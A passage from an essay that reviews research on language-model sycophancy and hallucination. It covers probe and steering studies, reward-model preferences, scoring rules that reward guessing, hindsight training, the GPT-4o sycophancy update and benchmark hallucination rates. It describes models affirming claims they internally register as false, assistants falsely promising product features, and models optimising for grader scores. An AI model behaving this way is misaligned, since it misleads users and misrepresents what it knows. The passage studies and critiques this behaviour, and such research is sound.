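In Gemma, a probe trained on either kind worked well on the other, and the two steering directions were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.84, against −0.11 in Llama). Gemma's shared direction seems more likely to be a general sign of giving way than of holding back a known truth, since an opinion has no such truth behind it. Llama's separate direction for facts could involve truth, but it could also reflect other differences between the two sets of conversations, which Baez and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't fully remove. Their probes also read the model's activity after it had finished its reply, when that activity would contain traces of what the model had just written.

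Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy into three supposed motives: warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. They gave Gemma-2-9B a persona for each and ran it through 948 situations involving social pressure. Probes identified the persona perfectly from layer 14 onwards. A language model that judged only the replies identified the correct one of five conditions 57.8% of the time.

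Perfect accuracy is unsurprising if the activity simply recorded which instructions the model had received. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without personas, using situations meant to create each kind of pressure, and the probe was still 96.7% accurate. But these situations also differ in wording, and the researchers warn that the differences may come from regularities in the text rather than from motives. Their interventions also show that steering can mislead, because it can produce a behaviour through directions the model doesn't depend on. Adding the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour, but removing the directions found for any of the modes changed the output by less than 7%.

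One explanation probably doesn't fit all of these results. Praise has its own direction, a stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" involve different heads, and Gemma and Llama treat facts and opinions differently. Approval could outweigh the truth when a user names a false answer, while truth plays no part in the same model's compliments. But separate directions could also feed into a single decision that weighs warmth, deference and a habit of following the text against the truth.

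### Whether a suppressed answer leaves a trace

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, suggests that models that write out their reasoning show signs of strain when they hide what they know, as people may. The study used four such models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each conversation the user shared a worry or a personal story and then suggested a wrong answer to a school science question. Duszenko kept only questions that the model answered correctly more than half the time when asked neutrally.

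To find the sentences that mattered, Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it, and calculated

importance = share correct from before − share correct from after

A sentence counted as a "sycophantic anchor" if it lowered the share by at least half. In one example, the user said a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, and suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation are the typical events at the edges of tectonic plates. At first the model favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, by about 220 to 1. After it wrote a sentence citing the village, the odds were about 11 to 1 in favour of the user's answer.

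Probes were 74 to 85% accurate at distinguishing these sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the right answer. Guessing would be 50% accurate. The sycophantic anchors were also easier to tell from neutral sentences than the correct ones were, by 13.5 percentage points in a model based on Llama and by 3 to 6 points in the others. Duszenko hypothesizes that the model has to suppress an answer it knows, and that doing so leaves a trace.

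That would be good evidence of a conflict, but there are simpler explanations. The Llama-based model, where the gap was largest, had 1,462 sycophantic anchors and only 360 correct ones, so the gap may only reflect how many examples of each the probe had to learn from. Sycophantic anchors also contained the word "user" ten times as often as correct ones, so the probe may have been picking up on wording. With a looser definition of an anchor, the probe beat a classifier that used only the words by 91.9% to 76.7% in the Llama-based model, but the two tied in another model, and the classifier did better in Falcon-H1R, by 75.9% to 67.2%. Duszenko suggests that Falcon's trace is in a component the probe didn't reach, but Falcon may equally have no trace beyond the words.

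If the hypothesis is right, models should leave stronger traces when they are more confident of the answer they abandon, which Duszenko proposes testing in later work. The probes were only 55 to 68% accurate at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and improved as the reasoning went on. This fits the finding by Islam and colleagues that a sycophantic model's reasoning usually shifts toward the user's view along with its answer.

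### What a truth probe reads

A probe trained on true and false statements may learn something that correlates with truth, such as a statement's familiarity or whether people would expect to hear it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four, so it wasn't just detecting the topic.

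The researchers also told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made false statements the expected ones, and they counted true statements as lies. A probe that detected only truth should then score near 0, and one that detected only whether a statement was expected should score near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they can't have been detecting only one or the other.

The truth probes did equally badly on sycophancy. Ying and colleagues had users who claimed scientific expertise suggest answers to the model. The probes could hardly distinguish replies in which the model changed its answer to match from replies in which it didn't, again scoring about 0.55. The model may still have represented its new answer as false without the probes detecting it, or it may have come to treat the answer as true because the user claimed to be an expert. A single probe trained on every kind of example,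 including the sycophantic ones, did distinguish the replies, but it could have learned to recognise sycophancy itself as well as falsehood.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports much better results. Probes trained to detect whether a user was wrong also separated true from false statements, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three of the four models tested. Pandey attributes the disagreement to differences in method, but a difference in what the studies compared may matter more. Pandey compared users who were wrong with users who were right, whether or not the model agreed with them, while Ying and colleagues compared answers the model had changed with answers it had kept. A model could register most users' mistakes but not the ones that change its answer.

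Even a probe that detects truth may rely on information the model doesn't use. When Ying and colleagues steered a model along a direction that tracked truth across all the types of truth they studied, its answers got slightly worse. Steering along directions specific to one type did make the model more confident in correct answers. Ying and colleagues conclude that the general direction may play no part in making the model's answers true.

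### Whether the truth moves the answer

Suppose a model has just told a user that a false claim is right. A researcher then removes the information that the claim is false and leaves everything else alone, including the user's opinion. If that information was still making the model less confident in its answer, the model should now be more likely to affirm the claim. In the previous section's example, where the model gave the claim a 10% chance of being true, the probability of affirming it would rise from 86% to 98%. The rise should be larger for claims the model considers less likely. If the user's opinion had already stopped the information from influencing the answer, the probability would be 98% before and after. The experiment has to measure probabilities because the model's stated answer would rarely change.

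No study here has quite this result, but Pandey's comes closest. Pandey ranked the attention heads in twelve open models in two ways. The first ranking used how much a head's output differed between users who were wrong and users who were right, and the second used how much it differed between false and true statements with no user involved. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Pandey then silenced these shared heads, replaced their output with its average, or deleted the direction that separates wrong users from right ones.

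| Model | What Pandey removed | Agreement with wrong users |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Shared heads, silenced | Rose from 28% to 81% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Direction | Rose from 10.5% to 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Direction | Rose by 27 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Direction | Rose by 10.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Shared heads, averaged | No clear change |
| Qwen3-8B | Shared heads, silenced | Fell by 61 points |

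In Gemma-2-2B, the shared heads had evidently been reducing agreement with the user. Silencing other heads with equally large weights had much less effect, and the model judged isolated statements about as well as before (70% correct, compared with 69% before). Every prompt included the user's opinion, so the result is evidence against the idea that an opinion always stops truth from influencing the model's answer. It is the best internal evidence so far that truth can counteract the influence of a user's opinion.

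The paper's title, however, is about the cases in which a model agrees anyway. The rise from 28% to 81% comes from prompts where Gemma had disagreed with the user. On the prompts where it had already agreed, agreement couldn't rise, so the figures don't show whether the truth still made Gemma less inclined to agree. They also don't show why the truth affected Gemma's answers, because a model that corrected users only because correction usually earns approval would respond to the same intervention.

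The signal Pandey removed may also have less to do with truth than it appears. Pandey measured the activity just before the model answered, when Gemma would have been about to say no to most of the wrong users and yes to most of the right ones. One end of the shared direction in Gemma favours words like "none" and "neither", and the other favours words like "yep" and "agreed". Part of the signal may therefore reflect the answer the model is about to give, and removing a signal for "no" would make it say yes more often. The steady accuracy on isolated statements suggests that this isn't the full explanation in Gemma-2-2B. It would help to know whether silencing the heads also made the model agree more with users who were right.

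The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama models are harder to interpret, because deleting a direction had a clear effect but averaging the heads didn't. Pandey attributes this to backup routes in large models that take over when a few heads fail. That is plausible, since the shared heads made up only about 1% of all heads in Llama-3.1-70B.

Qwen3-8B is the clearest example of a model that represents the truth without acting on it. A probe could separate true from false statements in its activity with an AUROC of 0.85. Yet the model agreed with every wrong user, and when asked to judge statements on their own, it was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Silencing the heads whose activity differed most between wrong and right users made it agree less, the opposite of what happened in Gemma-2-2B. Both models had a detectable internal signal that the user was wrong, but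 the signal reduced agreement only in Gemma-2-2B, presumably because their developers trained them differently.

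## How training rewards change what models say

If Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B respond differently to a user's mistake because their developers trained them differently, then indifference to truth may depend on what developers reward rather than being inherent to language models. Researchers can test this by training the same model with different rewards. In 2025, OpenAI unintentionally ran roughly this test on a product with hundreds of millions of users.

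### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that all five assistants they tested were sycophantic, and then looked for a cause in the choices of human raters. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train helpful assistants. In each pair, a person had picked the better answer. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

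P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

where each φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each α shows how much raters favoured that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been fitted to.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of what raters chose. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6%. This counts against DeVilling's claim in *The Polite Liar* that the reward never pushes a model towards truth. These raters rewarded both truth and agreement. (GPT-4 decided which answers were truthful, though, so the analysis would miss any error that GPT-4 missed.)

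In another experiment, a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply as convincing as possible, Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a similar reward model scored highest. The Claude 2 reward model scored this reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

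The 95% is less damning than it looks because the bare correction gave no details, so a fuller answer could win for that reason alone. The 45% may partly reflect gaps in the reward model's knowledge. The "hardest" misconceptions were those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, and a reward model from the same company may well have made the same mistakes.

Human raters made similar errors. They tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. The false replies seem to have convinced some of the raters, who couldn't look anything up. The agreeing replies weren't flattering them, because they weren't the users who held the misconceptions.

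Training on such a reward doesn't make every kind of sycophancy worse. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest, the answers repeated users' mistakes less often, but this repetition became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training must have contributed too. The reward model also selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for the truth to the start of the conversation it was scoring.

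*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines the same dataset and two others with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. The answers raters preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and raters often preferred validation most strongly where agreement was appropriate. Some of the apparent preference for flattery was therefore a reasonable preference for agreement with valid claims.

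### Guessing for marks

Flattery can't explain why a chatbot invents somebody's birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. They rely on Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that occur only once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. For example, a birdwatcher who keeps recording species for the first time has probably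 missed many others.

This result assumes that the base model is calibrated, roughly meaning that answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration, because a network whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low can reduce its penalty by adjusting them. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and less so afterwards. This is a problem for the view that text prediction causes indifference to truth, because the model's probabilities tracked the truth quite closely until later training weakened the connection. However, Kalai and colleagues note that later training also reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions.

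They think invented answers survive this later training because of how developers score models. Most tests give one mark for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, its expected score for guessing is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

which is better than the zero it gets for admitting ignorance. A guess would still pay with a 1% chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs one mark, the sum becomes

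0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

and the model does better by saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t and deduct t / (1 − t) marks for each error. A guess with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Marks lost for an error | Expected score of a 20% guess | Expected score of an 80% guess |
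|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Suppose two models can each answer 60 questions correctly on a 100-question test. For the other 40, one answers "I don't know" and the other guesses, with a 20% chance of being right each time. On average, the guesser gets 68 marks with 32 mistakes, while the other model gets 60 with none. If each mistake loses a mark, the guesser's average falls to 36. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but its marking scheme might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts.

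The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that this scoring caused DeepSeek to invent a birthday. Developers don't necessarily train on the tests they report, and Kalai and colleagues didn't compare the same model trained under two scoring rules. Their explanation is plausible because developers want good scores and tend to keep whatever raises them. The same arithmetic applies to training tasks that a program marks as right or wrong, if declining to answer earns nothing.

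A model that guesses in this way gets the most marks by giving the answer it considers most likely, so its answer depends on what it takes to be true. The score doesn't depend on how sure the model is, and a guess with a 20% chance of being right can sound certain. This misleads nobody in an exam, because examiners know that students guess, but someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday has no such warning. If the model guesses in the same way there, it misrepresents how much it knows, rather like Frankfurt's bullshitter, but it still chooses its answer by what it takes to be true.

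Kalai and colleagues describe a test that could show whether a model uses its confidence to decide when to answer. The experimenter states different confidence thresholds and checks whether the model declines more questions as the penalty for errors rises, or guesses just as often. Declining more would show that the model uses its confidence, though perhaps only to score higher, like Cova's scientist who checks his evidence because he wants a Nobel Prize. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would pass.

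### Rating after the purchase

Liang and colleagues changed the reward itself. In their simulated shop, training for immediate satisfaction had led assistants to assure customers that products had features they lacked. In the alternative, hindsight simulation, the simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates the outcome, and the rater sees that outcome before judging the service. A false claim about a television can raise a customer's hopes without making the picture any sharper. Even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong, they don't depend on what the assistant said, so misleading the customer about them doesn't improve its rating.

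They trained Llama-3-8b both ways and recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. They scored each outcome for the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
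|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers were almost equally satisfied with the two assistants at first, so the misleading one gained practically no approval by misleading them. Customers' initial satisfaction with the misleading assistant also did not correlate significantly with how well they had done. The two assistants started from the same model and differed in when the rater gave feedback, so the comparison is good evidence that the reward caused the false assurances.

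Hindsight training rewards truthfulness only when the customer discovers the truth. An assistant could learn from this to be truthful in general, or only to avoid false claims about features that customers would notice were missing. Liang and colleagues also gave both assistants a set of general tests that didn't involve customers. The average score for avoiding hallucination was 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.50 after hindsight training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. On a measure of sycophancy where lower is better, the scores were 0.685, 0.667 and 0.700, in the same order. So some of the improvement from hindsight training carried over to situations without customers, but not much, especially for sycophancy.

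### Penalising signs of flattery

Another approach keeps the raters' judgements and subtracts something for flattery. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on the internal activity of a reward model to give each answer a sycophancy score S. They then replaced the original reward R with

new reward = R − λS

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a user loves a mediocre poem. A gushing comment has a reward of 2.0 and a sycophancy score of 1.5, and a more measured comment has 1.7 and −0.5. The original reward favours the gushing comment. With λ at 0.4, the new rewards are 1.4 and 1.9, and the measured comment wins.

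To test the new reward, researchers asked the open model OpenChat-3.5 to comment on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem. For each request, they generated up to 32 comments and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more comments made the winning comment depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, and less under the new one.

OpenChat's weights stayed the same, so the experiment shows that the new reward picks better answers from those a model already produces, but not what would happen if developers trained a model on that reward. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle, and a model trained for long on the reward might well learn forms of flattery that the probe doesn't detect.

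There is also no correct opinion of a poem to check the comments against. A model that called every poem promising would get a perfect result, because its verdict would never depend on the user's opinion. The penalty removes a reward for flattery, but it doesn't reward the model for being right.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI said such behaviour could be dangerous as well as unpleasant,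 for instance for people's mental health.

OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

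A modest change in how the signals are weighted could have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 1.0. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.68. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the main signal still favours honesty.

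This resembles the outweighed-concern hypothesis, except that the weighing happens in the reward and not necessarily in the trained model. Training on a mixed reward might produce a model that weighs truth against approval whenever it answers. It might also produce one that has learned which topics call for accuracy and which call for praise, and that gives truth no weight on the topics that call for praise.

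The episode is useful as an experiment because it probably rules out next-word prediction as the cause of the increased sycophancy. Both versions had been through it, and OpenAI describes its updates to GPT-4o as new post-training. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and how recent its data was. It called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for sycophancy before and after. Its two posts also don't quite match, since OpenAI says in the first that it already trained its models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but in the second that the update introduced them as an additional reward. The ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

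Approval also affected the decision to release the update. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. So even a developer that trained purely for accuracy could end up with a flattering model if it made several versions and kept the one people enjoyed most.

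OpenAI says that the new instructions it gave the model on Sunday removed much of the harm before it restored the old version. So the model must still have been able to give more balanced answers after the update. The update had changed what the model did when nobody asked for balance. The two Llama 2 models were similar in that they lied less when told to be honest.

### How often current models guess

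Models on sale in late 2026 differ enormously in how willing they are to risk a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a company that compares models, asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

or the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, it was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Lack of knowledge isn't the reason, because only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than Astra did.

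Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is zero for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones. If this score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, we can use the published figures to work out how two of the leading models got their results.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Partial or not attempted | about 37% | about 10% |
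| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

These models are almost exactly like the two in Kalai and colleagues' argument. Fable 5.1 would score higher than Carbon on a test that counted only right answers, but Carbon scores higher when the test deducts a mark for each error.

Leaving out partial answers, Carbon was right about 93% of the time when it answered. No model in the comparison got more than 68% of all the questions right, so Carbon is very unlikely to have reached 93% by answering everything. It must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. Whether it answered therefore depended on something closely related to whether its answer would be right, which one wouldn't expect of a system that produces whatever sounds plausible.

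A low rate alone is much less impressive. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 0%. A high rate is also ambiguous, because a wrong answer may be a sincere mistake rather than a guess, and Artificial Analysis counts both. A model that knows a great deal also has only the hardest questions left to get wrong.

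The figures also depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, first listed its hallucination rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that its numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. Neither number is comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which comes from a newer model and a test of difficult questions, and excludes all right answers from the calculation.

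Developers don't publish enough about their training rewards for outsiders to tell whether the rewards caused these differences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. That would fit a model that optimises for high scores, but it is one reviewer's impression. Models also differ in size and training text, and either could affect how well they identify questions they can't answer reliably.

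Argon, Carbon and Astra all produce their answers one token at a time, so this can't explain why some models guess so much more than others. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that Carbon has merely learned when "I don't know" is the likely thing to say and is still bullshitting, but then the word "bullshit" doesn't distinguish Carbon from a model that guesses.

The differences can also change quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. Less than a year later, Carbon scored 54 on a version without the easiest questions, which Artificial Analysis had removed. Data on how often models made things up in 2023, or even in 2025, can support claims about the models of that year but not about how language models in general treat the truth.
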